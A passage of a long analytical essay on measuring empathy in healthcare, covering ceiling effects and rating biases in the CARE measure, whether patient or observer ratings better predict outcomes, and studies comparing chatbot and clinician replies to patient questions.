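The ceiling effect that Burt and colleagues considered arises because the questionnaire's highest option is "very good". The CARE measure has "excellent" above "very good", but many patients still give the maximum total. *Physician Empathy and Chronic Pain Outcomes* reports that about a quarter of patients did so while Mercer's team was developing the measure, as did nearly half of the Scottish nurses' patients later.

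The Jefferson patient scale has a smaller ceiling effect than the CARE questionnaire. When 84 patients filled in both, 55% gave the maximum CARE score and 18% gave the maximum Jefferson score. University of Texas at Austin's *The Relationship Between the Person Seeking and the Person Providing Care* describes the same pattern and argues that clinicians need a questionnaire with fewer scores bunched at the top, because they could learn from the differences between high scores.

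The same patients produced both percentages, so the gap comes from the forms, not the care. Similarly, *A Comparison of 4 Single-Question Measures of Patient Satisfaction* (2020) found that satisfaction scales with less of a ceiling effect had lower median scores. Scores from different forms therefore can't be compared directly.

Researchers sometimes handle the bunching of CARE scores by dividing them into two groups. The study of chronic pain classes a physician with a score of 30 or more as "very empathic", so a physician whom a patient marked "good" on all ten items would just qualify, although "good" is only the middle of the five grades.

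A ceiling effect in patient ratings hides differences between consultations that patients liked. It doesn't explain why some patients liked consultations that trained raters scored poorly, so it can only be part of the reason the ratings differ.

### Differences between countries and social groups

In *How empathic is your healthcare practitioner?*, Howick, Steinkopf and colleagues (2017) pooled CARE scores from 64 groups of patients in 15 countries and found an average of 40.48. The developers of the measure had reported an average of 45.75, with only 5% of scores below 40.72, so Howick and colleagues place their pooled average in the bottom 5%. Yet the same score looks high if judged by the wording on the form, because it averages slightly better than "very good" per item.

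Average ratings differed widely between countries, from 44.88 in Australia and 44.56 in the United States to 40.73 in Germany and 33.46 in Hong Kong. Patients in Hong Kong may receive less empathic care, or they may mark more strictly. Consultation length gives some support to the first explanation. Groups whose consultations averaged at least ten minutes gave an average rating of 42.60, compared with 34.93 for shorter consultations, and about half of the groups with short consultations came from Hong Kong. Because of this overlap, we can't tell from these averages how much of the difference is due to time and how much to marking habits. *The influence of “bad news” and “neutral/good news” on patients' perception*, a study of cancer consultations, supports the second explanation. It notes that the Chinese version of the CARE measure has shown no ceiling effect, and suggests that a more developed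 "review culture" may be the reason.

Howick and colleagues add that patients may want to please their practitioners, and that most of the studies they pooled didn't report how many patients responded.

Within countries, the differences between social groups look much smaller. *Socioeconomic, racial and ethnic differences in patient experience of clinician empathy* (Roberts, Puri and colleagues, 2021) pooled 18 studies with 9,708 patients. Patients of low socioeconomic status gave CARE scores 0.87 points lower than others (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 1.72). Non-white patients gave scores 0.57 points lower than white patients, but this difference was not statistically significant. Roberts and colleagues knew of no research on how large a difference in CARE scores has to be to matter, and no study that tested whether disadvantaged patients expect less empathy, which could affect their scores.

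If disadvantaged patients expect less, they may rate ordinary care higher, and the true gap would then be larger than 0.87. An experiment in England suggests that this can happen. In *Understanding negative feedback from South Asian patients*, Burt, Abel and colleagues (2016) showed videos of acted GP consultations to 564 White British and 564 Pakistani adults. Each person rated three of the 16 videos from 0 to 100, and the doctor communicated badly in half of the 16. Pakistani viewers gave an average of 67.3 and White British viewers 57.4, although in national surveys Pakistani patients rate their own doctors lower than White British patients do. Burt and colleagues conclude that Pakistani patients receive worse care and that the surveys understate the gap.

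The two groups rated the good consultations similarly. Pakistani viewers' scores ranged from about 1 point lower to 6 points higher than the other group's, depending on the viewers' age. For the poor consultations, their scores were 10 points higher among the youngest viewers and 28 points higher among the oldest. None of the viewers knew the doctor, needed anything from him, or had reason to fear for his career, so ratings can differ most for poor consultations even without the personal loyalty and dependence that came up in the interviews. General respect for doctors or lower expectations could be enough to produce this pattern.

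Viewers were much more willing than patients to give low marks. They answered "poor" or "very poor" 26.6% of the time, compared with 2.6% in the national survey. Much of that gap must come from the viewers being shown so many bad consultations, but Burt and colleagues also cite a review that found people are commonly more critical of others' care than patients are of their own.

### Whether averaging over many patients solves the problem

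One reply to these worries is that individual patients' errors cancel out in a large enough sample. Burt and colleagues illustrated this by simulating 100 doctors, each with a fixed skill score from raters. They drew each doctor's patient scores at random between a lower limit and 100, with a higher lower limit for more skilled doctors. The correlation between patients' scores and skill was weak with one patient per doctor, but rose to 0.97 with 30.

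The result follows almost entirely from the assumptions. Suppose patients' scores range from 40 to 100 for a doctor with a skill score of 3, and from 70 to 100 for a doctor with a skill score of 6. With enough patients, the averages will be close to 70 and 85. Only skill makes the doctors' averages differ in the simulation, so a large sample will rank them by skill. Burt and colleagues say that the simulation is only illustrative, but they later cite it as confirmation that enough patient scores will correlate strongly with raters' scores.

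Averaging removes errors that differ from patient to patient, but not errors that a doctor's patients share. Suppose completely frank ratings would average 60 for doctor A and 70 for doctor B. Doctor A has worked in the village for 30 years, and patients' loyalty adds 25 points to the average. Doctor B is new and gains only 5. Their averages will settle at 85 and 75, in the wrong order. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 20, increasing the number of patients per doctor from 30 to 1,000 cuts the margin of error on the difference between the averages from about 10 points to about 2, which makes the wrong ranking look more certain.

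If loyalty added the same 15 points for every doctor, the order would stay right and only the level would be wrong. That is the situation in which Burt and colleagues' advice works: use patients' averages to compare doctors, but don't take a high average as proof of good communication. The advice fails if the bias varies between doctors. If bias is unrelated to skill, the correlation between a doctor's average score and skill is

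correlation = s / √(s² + b² + e² / n)

where s is the spread of the doctors' skill, b is the spread of the bias between doctors, e is the spread of scores among patients of the same doctor (all as standard deviations), and n is the number of patients per doctor. With s = 5 and e = 20, the results are:

| Patients per doctor | Same bias for every doctor (b = 0) | Bias varies as much as skill (b = 5) |
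|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 30 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.71 |

Reliability doesn't reveal the problem, because the usual calculation treats every stable difference between doctors as real. In this example, the varying bias raises the reliability of an average over 100 patients from 0.86 to 0.93.

Pakistani viewers aged 45 to 54 scored the poor consultations in the English videos 19 points higher than White British viewers of the same age did. If real patients scored the same way, two doctors who communicated equally badly could receive scores 19 points apart because they served different communities. Surveying more patients would not remove this bias. Adjusting statistically for patients' backgrounds can reduce it, but only if researchers know which characteristics matter.

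If patients and observers measure different things, averaging patients' ratings gives a good estimate of how a doctor's patients typically felt, which may still differ from how well the doctor followed good practice. A popular chatbot can collect enough user ratings to nearly eliminate random error, but averaging would not reduce a bias that users share.

### Evidence that would separate the two explanations

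The interviews make it very likely that some patients hold back criticism, but this reluctance is a poor explanation for Colin's praise and Emma's second thoughts. Nobody knows how much each explanation contributes. Three experiments would help measure this, because the two explanations predict different results.

| Experiment | If patients hold back criticism | If patients and observers measure different things |
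|---|---|---|
| Promise a random half of patients that their doctor will never see any result | These patients give poor consultations lower scores and agree more with raters | Little changes |
| Tell raters about the patient's worries and history before they watch | Little changes | Raters who try to judge the effect on the patient agree more with the patient |
| Ask patients both what the doctor did and how they felt afterwards | Both answers are too favourable | Patients and raters agree about what the doctor did, but not about its effect |

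Promising patients confidentiality would address their fear of getting a doctor into trouble, but not their gratitude or habit of making allowances. If their ratings didn't change, they might still be reluctant to criticise for those reasons. Asking patients what the doctor did is more informative, because raters can check the answers against the recording. If a patient says the doctor asked about her worries when he didn't, a difference in viewpoint can't explain the error.

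These experiments would have to be much larger than the English study, in which Burt and colleagues' raters scored 56 consultations. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the correlation from 0.3 to 0.5, researchers would need about 275 consultations with the promise of secrecy and another 275 without it.

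## Which rating better predicts how patients fare

When patients and trained observers disagree about a doctor's empathy, researchers can check whose scores better predict how the patients fare. If patients who gave their doctors high scores recovered better, but observers' scores did not predict recovery, that would be a good reason to trust the patients' scores.

A score can predict recovery without measuring empathy. Hopeful patients may recover faster and also rate their doctors higher, in which case CARE scores would predict recovery partly because they reflect hope. The choice of outcome can also determine which rating predicts better. The Jefferson patient scale correlated at 0.93 with satisfaction in its American validation study, so it would predict satisfaction better than almost any observer's rating. Empathy can also matter without affecting anything later. Feeling understood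 is valuable in itself to a dying patient, and her report of it is an outcome rather than a predictor of one.

### What psychotherapy research shows

Most of the evidence comes from psychotherapy. *Therapist empathy and client outcome* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2018) pooled 82 samples with 6,138 clients and found a correlation of 0.28 between the therapist's empathy and the client's outcome (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.33). With a correlation of that size, if two clients were chosen at random, the one whose therapist had the higher empathy score would do better about 59% of the time. The correlation varied considerably between studies.

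Ratings by clients, observers and therapists all predicted outcome better than measures of empathic accuracy did. To measure accuracy, researchers have the therapist fill in a personality scale or symptom list as they think the client would, and then compare it with the client's own answers. An earlier edition of the review, Elliott, Bohart and colleagues (2011), in *Empathy*, gives separate figures, based on 59 samples and 3,599 clients:

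| Source of the empathy score | Average correlation with outcome | Sets of results |
|---|---|---|
| Client | 0.32 | 38 |
| Observer | 0.25 | 27 |
| Therapist | 0.20 | 11 |
| Empathic accuracy | 0.08 | 5 |

Clients' ratings predicted outcome significantly better than the accuracy measures did, but not significantly better than observers' or therapists' ratings. Mad in America, a mental health website, reports that clients' ratings also predicted outcome best in the 2018 edition. That edition updates the earlier one and presumably shares many of its studies, so it is weaker confirmation than an independent review would be.

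The comparison may also be unfair to observers. In the older studies, raters typically heard only two to five minutes of a session, while clients sat through all of it. Most of the figures for clients and observers also come from different studies, so differences between the therapies or the clients could explain the gap. Researchers could make a fairer comparison by collecting both ratings for the same clients. If the two ratings correlated at 0.3, the study would need about 2,000 clients to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 0.32 and 0.25.

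Research on the alliance, a concept related to empathy, also gives little reason to prefer either rater. The alliance is the sense of collaboration and partnership between therapist and client. Flückiger (2018) reports that across more than 300 studies, a better alliance was associated with better outcomes, whichever party rated the alliance.

The low figure for empathic accuracy is surprising, since nearly every definition of empathy includes understanding the other person. One of the patient's main advantages over an observer is that she can check the doctor's understanding against her real worry, and that advantage would count for less if accurate understanding made no difference to how she fared. But the figure comes from only five sets of results, and predicting how a client would fill in a personality scale differs from grasping what she feels at the moment. *Therapists' Empathic Accuracy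 Toward Their Clients' Emotions* (2019), which comes closer to measuring that grasp of feelings, reports that clients had more symptoms at the next session when therapists had misjudged their positive emotions.

### Counting empathic remarks

The observers behind the figure of 0.25 mostly judged how good the therapist's empathy was, and counting empathic remarks gives a much weaker correlation. *Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2023) pooled 43 samples with 2,710 clients. An empathic reflection is a remark meant to convey the therapist's understanding of what the client means or feels. In nearly all of these studies, observers identified the reflections. The presence or frequency of reflections correlated at 0.03 with outcome after therapy (95% confidence interval −0.06 to 0.13), and was no better at predicting what clients did next in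 the session.

In their review, Elliott and colleagues entered a result as exactly 0 if the study reported only that it was not significant, which pulls that average towards zero. But less precise studies tended to report larger effects, which suggests that the average is, if anything, too high. In an older tally of 14 studies, eight found no association, five found a negative one and one found a positive one.

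A coder who counts a therapist's reflections gives them equal credit whether the client accepts or rejects them. In one session with a client called Paula, the therapist sums up how Paula is learning to take control without being too aggressive, and Paula readily agrees. In an earlier session, the therapist guesses at the reason for Paula's feelings of failure, and Paula sighs, pauses for almost nine seconds and says no. VR-CoDES, the Verona system, could record the sigh as a new cue, but not as evidence that the guess was wrong.

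Therapists may also offer more reflections when a client is stuck, so even helpful reflections could be associated with poor outcomes, just as people who take more painkillers tend to be in more pain. The review therefore shows that an observer who only counts reflections learns almost nothing about how the client will fare, not that reflections are useless. Most of the studies concerned motivational interviewing for substance misuse, so the result may not carry over to a visit about a lung scan. Still, it is consistent with the study of Swiss GPs, where the number of empathic statements did not predict patients' opinions of the visit.

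Elliott and colleagues found no quantitative research on how well therapists delivered their reflections, although close analyses of transcripts like Paula's describe how reflections succeed or fail. They recommend studying whole sequences, in which the client reveals something, the therapist responds, and the client confirms or rejects the response. The coding systems used in medicine cover the first two steps, which makes them better than a simple count, but none of these studies tested whether they also predict patient outcomes better.

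### When one patient supplies both scores

Suppose a patient fills in the CARE empathy form and an anxiety questionnaire together on a good day. Her good mood will improve both scores. If enough patients answer this way, empathy will seem to predict lower anxiety even if it has no effect on it.

The size of this false correlation is easy to work out in a simple case. If mood accounts for a share *a* of the variation in empathy scores and a share *b* of the variation in outcome scores, and nothing else connects the two, then

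correlation = √(a × b)

If mood accounted for 28% of the variation in both clients' empathy ratings and their outcome scores, it would by itself produce the correlation of 0.28 that Elliott's team found in 2018. That is an extreme case. Many therapy studies also measure change in symptoms, and subtracting the first score from the last largely removes the effect of a client's lifelong habit of answering cheerfully, though not the effect of their mood on the day of the last questionnaire. But even if mood accounted for just 7% of the variation in each score, it would add about 0.07 to the clients' correlation, which is the entire gap between the clients' 0.32 and the observers' 0.25.

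General satisfaction can have the same effect as mood. In 2011, Elliott and colleagues counted both clients' satisfaction and changes in their symptoms as outcomes. Empathy predicted global outcomes such as satisfaction slightly better than other outcomes, and the researchers acknowledge that satisfaction begins to overlap with empathy.

Hoffstädt and colleagues asked their 41 Dutch breast cancer patients about empathy, distress and satisfaction after their consultation. Patients who rated the oncologist's empathy ten points higher out of 100 scored about 3 points lower on a 50-point distress scale and about half a point higher out of 10 on satisfaction with the oncologist's communication. The link with satisfaction is close to circular, because a patient who rates her oncologist as empathic is already praising how the oncologist communicated. The link with distress is more interesting, but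 patients who felt calmer may have remembered the oncologist as kinder.

*Physician Empathy and Chronic Pain Outcomes*, a much larger study with the same weakness, followed 1,470 American adults with chronic low back pain for a year. The patients filled in the CARE measure at the start and reported their pain, disability and quality of life every three months. After adjustment for age, other illnesses, treatments and many other factors, patients who gave their physician at least 30 out of 50 averaged 6.3 out of 10 for pain, compared with 6.7 for the others. On a 24-point disability scale, they averaged 14.9, compared with 16.8. Across all the outcomes, the two groups differed by 0.21 to 0.30 standard deviations, equivalent to a correlation of only about 0.1.

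In the paper, empathy was also more strongly associated with good outcomes than opioids or back surgery were. This doesn't mean empathy works better than surgery, because patients usually have surgery when their backs are very bad. Surgery will therefore look ineffective in any study that doesn't fully account for how bad their backs were beforehand.

Observers' scores can also share a source. *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using Large Language Model–Based Assessments* used a language model to assess 1,573 therapy sessions and found a small association between the therapist's empathy and how much the client disclosed (coefficient 0.086). If a single model scores both sides of a conversation, an error in how it reads the transcript could affect both scores, much as a patient's mood does. Disclosure is also only a step in therapy and doesn't show that the client got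 better.

### When the outcome comes before the rating

Getting better can make a patient rate the doctor more highly, which researchers call reverse causation. For example, if a woman fills in the CARE form the same afternoon she learns from a second scan that a spot hasn't grown, relief may raise the scores she gives her doctor for warmth and listening, even though the doctor had no influence over the scan.

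The risk is greatest when patients rate empathy long after treatment. Vitinius, Tieden and colleagues studied 86 people who had received psychotherapy as inpatients in Cologne (*Perceived Psychotherapist's Empathy and Therapy Motivation as Determinants of Long-Term Therapy Success*, 2018). They measured depression at admission and 10 to 38 months after discharge. Patients rated their therapist on the CARE measure only at that follow-up. Each extra point in the average CARE answer was associated with about 70% lower odds of being among the third of patients who had improved least (odds ratio 0.31, 95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.85).

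Vitinius and colleagues acknowledge that a successful therapy may have improved patients' memory of the therapist. Waiting to survey patients created this risk, but they did so partly because inpatients might have felt obliged to give flattering answers while still on the ward. The result also depended on the cutoff, as CARE scores no longer differed significantly when they compared the quarter of patients with the worst results, instead of the worst third, with everyone else.

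In the back pain study, patients rated empathy before the year of follow-up began, so their outcomes during that year could not have influenced the first rating. But their physicians were already treating their pain, so earlier relief or disappointment could have. The gap in outcomes between patients of higher-rated and lower-rated physicians generally did not widen during the year, although it would be expected to if empathy kept producing new benefits. A steady gap could mean that empathy had helped patients earlier, but also that people in less pain think better of their doctors. The researchers didn't design the study to detect a widening gap, so they could have missed a small increase.

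Cooper, Saxon and colleagues (2025), in *Therapist Interpersonal Skills and Outcomes for Young People*, handled timing better by using early ratings to predict later improvement. In London schools, 167 pupils aged 13 to 16 rated their counsellor's empathy, warmth, acceptance and congruence, meaning how genuine the counsellor seemed. These ratings explained about 3% of the change, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.17. For distress and well-being, the best-fitting model used congruence alone. This makes it harder to validate an empathy questionnaire by prediction, because the pupils' sense that the counsellor was genuine predicted these outcomes better. Using early ratings reduced the problem of reverse causation, but the pupils also reported their own outcomes, so both measures still came from the same source.

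Even an early rating by an independent observer can mislead. Elliott's team suggest in their 2018 review, as quoted by Mad in America, that empathy may depend on the client as much as on the therapist. A client who talks openly about her feelings is easier to understand, and she may also be more likely to recover whoever treats her. An observer would then see more empathy in the sessions of clients who were going to do well anyway.

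Measuring a therapist's general skill, rather than empathy towards one client, partly avoids this problem. In *Therapist facilitative interpersonal skills and training status*, a randomised trial, 23 therapists each saw two clients for seven sessions. Clients improved more when their therapist had strong rather than weak interpersonal skills, though these skills include more than empathy.

Experiments can rule out reverse causation by assigning some practitioners at random to be more empathic. The back pain paper cites a systematic review of such trials, which found modest benefits for several conditions, but the evidence was of low quality and no trial followed patients for more than three weeks. These trials can show that practitioners' behavior affects patients, but not whether patients or observers measure that behavior better.

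### Outcomes that someone else can check

Westendorp, Stouthard and colleagues (2021), in *The power of clinician-expressed empathy to increase information recall*, used the recordings from the same 41 Dutch cancer consultations to study recall, one of the few outcomes that don't depend on the patient's opinion. They tested what the women remembered about their treatment and compared their answers with transcripts. Researchers also listened to the recordings and, rather than coding each utterance, rated the oncologist's empathy from 0 to 100, considering tone of voice, interruptions, interest in the patient and responses to emotion.

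The women remembered 61% of the information on average. Recall was about 7 percentage points higher for every ten-point increase in empathy (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 13.8). This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.33, close to that for clients' ratings in psychotherapy, but with so few patients the true value could be near zero. Reduced anxiety did not explain the link.

One researcher both rated empathy and helped score the women's recall, so the two measurements were not fully independent. The amount of information also varied between consultations, which could have affected both empathy and recall. An oncologist with little to report has more time for the patient's feelings, and a patient can more easily remember most of a short list. Westendorp and colleagues cite experiments that avoid this problem, in which people watching filmed consultations remembered more when the oncologist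 was more reassuring. They also cite a review of cancer care in general that found no clear link between empathy and recall.

The researchers' empathy ratings averaged 59.4, far below the patients' average of 85.5. One paper found that the patients' ratings predicted how they felt, and a separate paper found that the researchers' ratings predicted what the patients remembered. Using both sets of ratings to predict the same outcomes would have compared them directly, though with only 41 patients the test would have been weak.

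The table sorts the studies by whether the same person supplied the empathy score and the outcome.

| Study | Who scored empathy | Outcome | Same person? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Physician Empathy and Chronic Pain Outcomes* | 1,470 patients | Pain, disability, quality of life | Yes | 0.21 to 0.30 standard deviations better |
| Hoffstädt and colleagues | 41 patients | Anxiety, distress, satisfaction | Yes | All significantly better |
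| Vitinius and colleagues | 86 patients | Depression | Yes | Odds ratio 0.31 for little or no improvement |
| Cooper and colleagues | 167 pupils | Distress, well-being, satisfaction | Yes | About 3% of change |
| Surchat and colleagues | Observers, 244 consultations | Satisfaction, quality, trust | No | No significant link |
| Westendorp and colleagues | Observers, 41 consultations | Recall, checked against transcripts | Mostly no | Correlation of about 0.33 |

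Every study in which patients rated empathy found a link between their ratings and how they fared, but in each one the patients also reported the outcome. A fairer test of patients' ratings would use an outcome they don't report themselves, such as blood sugar or a return to hospital.

The outcomes in the Swiss study by Surchat and colleagues were patients' opinions of the visit, not their health, so the study doesn't show that observers' scores are worthless. Software also scored how closely the pitch of the doctor's and patient's voices rose and fell together, on a scale from −1 to 1, and this score did predict all three outcomes. An increase of 0.25, about the typical spread between consultations, went with 1.4 to 1.8 times the odds of a top score, depending on the outcome. So patients' opinions did reflect something in the conversation that the observers' empathy scores had missed. It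 may not have been the doctor's empathy, since patients who already trusted their doctor may have matched their voice to the doctor's. This measure can't be used for text chats, which have no vocal pitch.

### How far prediction favours either rating

In the raw figures, patients' ratings of empathy predict how they fare slightly better than observers' ratings of its quality do. The difference is not statistically reliable, and a modest effect of mood could account for all of it. The evidence against using simple counts of empathic remarks as a predictor is much stronger. If observers set the standard for chatbots, this evidence favours having them judge how well a reply fits what the user said rather than count phrases like "that sounds hard".

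Cooper and colleagues cite one direct comparison, published in 1968. Observers' ratings of the counsellor's congruence, or genuineness, correlated at 0.88 with change in how clients saw themselves, while clients' own ratings correlated at 0.01. I would not treat this result as evidence that observers predict better, because the study measured congruence rather than empathy, and 0.88 is higher than one would expect even between two good measures of the same thing, given normal measurement error.

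The case for using both ratings is stronger than the case for choosing one. If clients' ratings correlate at 0.32 with outcome, observers' ratings at 0.25, and the two ratings at 0.3 with each other, combining them would explain about 13% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 10% for clients' ratings alone. Dropping either rating would therefore lose information. The improvement wouldn't prove that the two measure different things, because averaging two noisy measures of the same thing also improves prediction.

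Researchers could test which rating better predicts outcomes more easily with chatbots than in clinics. They could have users rate an early conversation, have observers rate its transcript without knowing how the user fared, and then measure an outcome that neither group reports, such as the step counts used in a trial of a coaching chatbot. A chatbot with many users could supply the roughly 2,000 people needed to detect a difference between the two ratings' correlations with that outcome.

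## Who has rated chatbot empathy so far, and with what questions

In published comparisons of chatbots' and clinicians' empathy, the raters were usually clinicians or other readers who took no part in the exchange, and they usually answered a single question about a written reply. Most of these comparisons used neither patient questionnaires nor trained coders, who classify sentences by written definitions.

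### The study that set the pattern

Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, randomly drew 195 questions posted in October 2022 on AskDocs, a Reddit forum where doctors volunteer answers. That December they entered each question into ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released a few weeks earlier. Three health professionals from a team of five then read each question with both answers, shown in random order and without the writers' names.

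They rated "the empathy or bedside manner provided" on a five-point scale from "not empathetic" (1) to "very empathetic" (5). ChatGPT averaged 3.65 and the doctors 2.15. 45.1% of ChatGPT's replies scored at least 4, compared with 4.6% of the doctors', a ratio of almost ten to one. That ratio depends heavily on the cut-off, and falls to about four to one (85.1% and 19.5%) for scores of at least 3.

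Two replies to the same question show how hard it is to know what the raters were responding to. A person had splashed bleach in an eye and was afraid of going blind. The doctor said it sounded as if they would be fine, advised flushing the eye and gave the number for Poison Control. ChatGPT said it was sorry to hear about the accident and gave detailed instructions. The doctor's reply scored 2.33 for empathy and ChatGPT's scored 4.67.

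ChatGPT also earned 4.67 for empathy for its reply to a runner who had hit their head on a metal bar. The reply explains concussion, lists warning signs and advises rest, but expresses no sympathy. The doctor's reply was also a list of warning signs. The raters scored its information slightly higher than ChatGPT's (4.67 against 4.33) but gave it only 2.33 for empathy. A coder using VR-CoDES would probably have classed both replies as information and advice.

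Ayers and colleagues acknowledge that their raters may have mistaken length for empathy. ChatGPT's replies averaged 211 words, while the doctors' averaged 52. Raters preferred ChatGPT's reply in 78.6% of all comparisons, but in only 62.0% of those where the doctor's reply was among the longest quarter. Ayers and colleagues also note that the raters were co-authors, that nobody had validated the rating question, and that patients might have judged differently. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* reports that laypeople recruited online later ranked the two sets of replies the same way, but they weren't the patients who had asked the questions either.

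### Fifteen studies, and nobody who had used the chatbot

Many researchers copied this design. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the 15 comparisons found up to November 2024. In 13 of them, at least one chatbot scored significantly higher than the humans.

Howcroft and colleagues pooled the thirteen studies that reported enough detail. To compare scores from different scales, they divided each difference between the average chatbot and human scores by the standard deviation of the scores. Overall, chatbots scored 0.87 standard deviations higher (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.20). With a difference of that size, a randomly chosen chatbot reply has a 73% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen human one.

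The results behind that average ranged from 0.99 standard deviations in favour of dermatologists to 2.08 in favour of a chatbot that answered patients' complaints. Among the nine studies of GPT-4, a later OpenAI model, the average was 1.03. Given the variation that Howcroft and colleagues report between those nine, a new study of the same kind could be expected to find a difference of anywhere from about 0 to 2.1.

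Sorting the 15 studies by who did the rating shows what kind of evidence this is.

| Who rated the replies | Studies | What they were asked to do | Who scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health professionals only | 5 | Mostly answer one question | Chatbot in all 5 |
| Health professionals and patients | 3 | Answer one question | Chatbot in all 3 |
| Health professionals and laypeople | 3 | Answer one question | Chatbot in 2, doctors in 1 |
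| Students and trainees | 2 | Answer one question | Chatbot in both |
| Patients only | 1 | Fill in the CARE measure | Chatbot |
| Coders | 1 | Count empathic phrases | Clinicians |
| People who had consulted the chatbot | 0 | – | – |

Patients took part in only four of the studies, always as proxies rating replies to someone else's question. Most of the clinicians had no written criteria beyond the labels on the scale, so they were not trained observers in the sense that Burt's GP raters were.

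Fourteen of the 15 studies used no validated instrument, and their questions differed in what they measured. Raters in one study were asked how "empathetic or friendly" the reply was, so a cheerful reply that missed the patient's worry could score well. Raters in another were asked about compassion. In a study by Small and colleagues, reviewers first decided whether they could use a draft and then ticked empathy as one of the reasons. Xu and colleagues' question about conveying "understanding and care for patient concerns" is much closer to the usual definitions of empathy.

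A single question can produce reliable scores. In *Physician Versus Large Language Model Chatbot Responses to Web-Based Questions*, a comparison of replies to autistic patients in China, the reliability of the health professionals' empathy scores was 0.86. But raters can agree closely because they share a professional idea of a good reply, and their agreement doesn't show whether patients share that idea. The same raters gave ChatGPT 3.64 out of 5, doctors 3.13 and another chatbot, ERNIE Bot, 3.11, so only ChatGPT scored higher than the doctors.

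The humans in these comparisons often had little chance to show empathy. Some were volunteers on a public forum, and others were reception nurses or staff who handle complaints. Only two of the 15 studies used clinicians who were answering their own patients and could see the patients' records. In Small's study, reviewers rated the chatbot 0.48 standard deviations higher than the clinicians, while in the other, dermatologists were rated 0.99 standard deviations higher than the chatbot.

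A newer review by Richter, Buszello and colleagues (2026), *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, pooled four studies and found chatbots 1.02 standard deviations ahead on empathy. But its evidence is largely the same as that of Howcroft and colleagues, who had already covered Ayers and at least two of the other studies behind its main empathy results.

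Nearly all of this research also concerns GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old. *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* tested somewhat newer models on Reddit questions, but its assessors were still judging answers to strangers' posts. They disagreed that replies were empathetic more often for GPT-5 than for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and they judged replies from Reddit users marked as physicians even more negatively.

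### The one study that used the CARE measure

Maida, Moccia and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGPT vs. neurologists*, asked people with multiple sclerosis to rate the empathy of written replies using the CARE measure. Twenty-four Italian neurologists gathered common questions from patients' emails and chose four. Five other neurologists agreed on a reply to each, and ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, wrote its own. Five more neurologists checked ChatGPT's replies and found no errors.

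The researchers invited 2,854 patients to rate both sets of replies without knowing who had written them, and 1,133 took part.

| Question | ChatGPT's CARE score | Neurologists' CARE score | Difference | Preferred ChatGPT's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What can I do about feeling more tired in summer? | 34.24 | 28.91 | +5.33 | 69% |
| My brain scan shows a new lesion. What now? | 31.25 | 30.89 | +0.36 | 59% |
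| I tire more easily on long walks. Is this a relapse? | 32.38 | 31.58 | +0.80 | 39% |
| Can I take this antibiotic for a urinary infection? | 29.54 | 30.87 | −1.33 | 38% |

After adjusting for patients' characteristics, Maida and colleagues found that ChatGPT scored 1.38 points higher than the neurologists on the scale from 10 to 50 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 2.11). Howcroft's review expresses this difference as 0.15 standard deviations, the smallest of the 12 pooled results that favoured a chatbot. With a difference of that size, a randomly chosen score for ChatGPT would be higher than one for the neurologists about 54% of the time.

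The chatbot's entire advantage comes from the question about summer tiredness. Across the other three questions, the average difference is −0.06. The confidence interval accounts for variation between the many patients, but not for the choice of questions. If the four questions are treated as a sample of what patients ask, the margin of error on their average difference is about 4.5 points either way, so four other questions could easily have favoured the neurologists.

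Patients also didn't always prefer the reply with the higher CARE score. On the question about a relapse, ChatGPT scored slightly higher for empathy, but 61% preferred the neurologists' reply. Overall satisfaction with the two sets of replies was almost identical.

### What the CARE measure loses without a consultation

Patients use the CARE form to report on their own consultation. Someone who reads a reply to another person's question has had no consultation to report on, but Maida and colleagues changed only one piece of the form's wording to suit written replies.

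The reader can't answer three of the ten items. She can't say whether the doctor let her tell her story, because she told none, or whether the doctor listened closely or made a plan with her. Strictly, she should tick "does not apply" for all three, and under the standard rule that would be enough to discard the form.

A reader who answers anyway most likely relies on her general impression of the text instead. High internal consistency wouldn't reveal the problem, as with any halo effect.

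The item on understanding her concerns loses the most meaning when a proxy rates it, because the proxy can't check the reply against her real worry. People with multiple sclerosis are about as good as proxy raters get, since many will have wondered about a new lesion themselves, but none of them knew why the sender of the email was asking. Another patient with a spot on her lung would understand much of the fear in the woman's message to her clinic, but couldn't know about her son.

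The reader also has no history with the author, which removes the loyalty and gratitude that can inflate patients' scores, as well as any trust a doctor may have earned. The replies in Maida's study averaged about 31 or 32 points, whoever wrote them, while the average across Howick's 64 groups of patients was 40.48. The gap may come from the missing relationship, the brevity of the replies or Italian scoring habits. Whatever the cause, readers' CARE scores for a chatbot can't be compared with patients' CARE scores for a clinic.

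Comparing the two replies with each other is safer because readers lack the same information about both. The 1.38 points estimate how much more caring one reply seems to people with the disease.

### When patients and clinicians rate the same replies

In several studies, clinicians and patients with the relevant illness rated the same replies. The two groups agreed in some studies but not in others. All of the patients were proxy raters.

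Patients and physicians saw almost the same gap in empathy between doctors' and a chatbot's replies to cancer questions from Reddit. In *Patient perceptions of empathy in physician and artificial intelligence chatbot responses*, Chen, Chauhan and colleagues (2025) asked 45 patients at a Toronto cancer centre to rate replies from doctors and from Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. On a five-point scale, the patients gave the doctors an average of 2.01 and the first version of Claude 3.35. Three physicians had earlier given the same replies 2.24 and 3.51.

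A later version of Claude scored highest, at 4.11, after a series of prompts told it to identify the patient's emotion and write a reply high in emotional and cognitive empathy. The prompts defined both kinds of empathy, and Chen and colleagues gave the raters nearly identical definitions. Claude therefore effectively had the rating criteria when it wrote its replies, unlike the doctors on Reddit.

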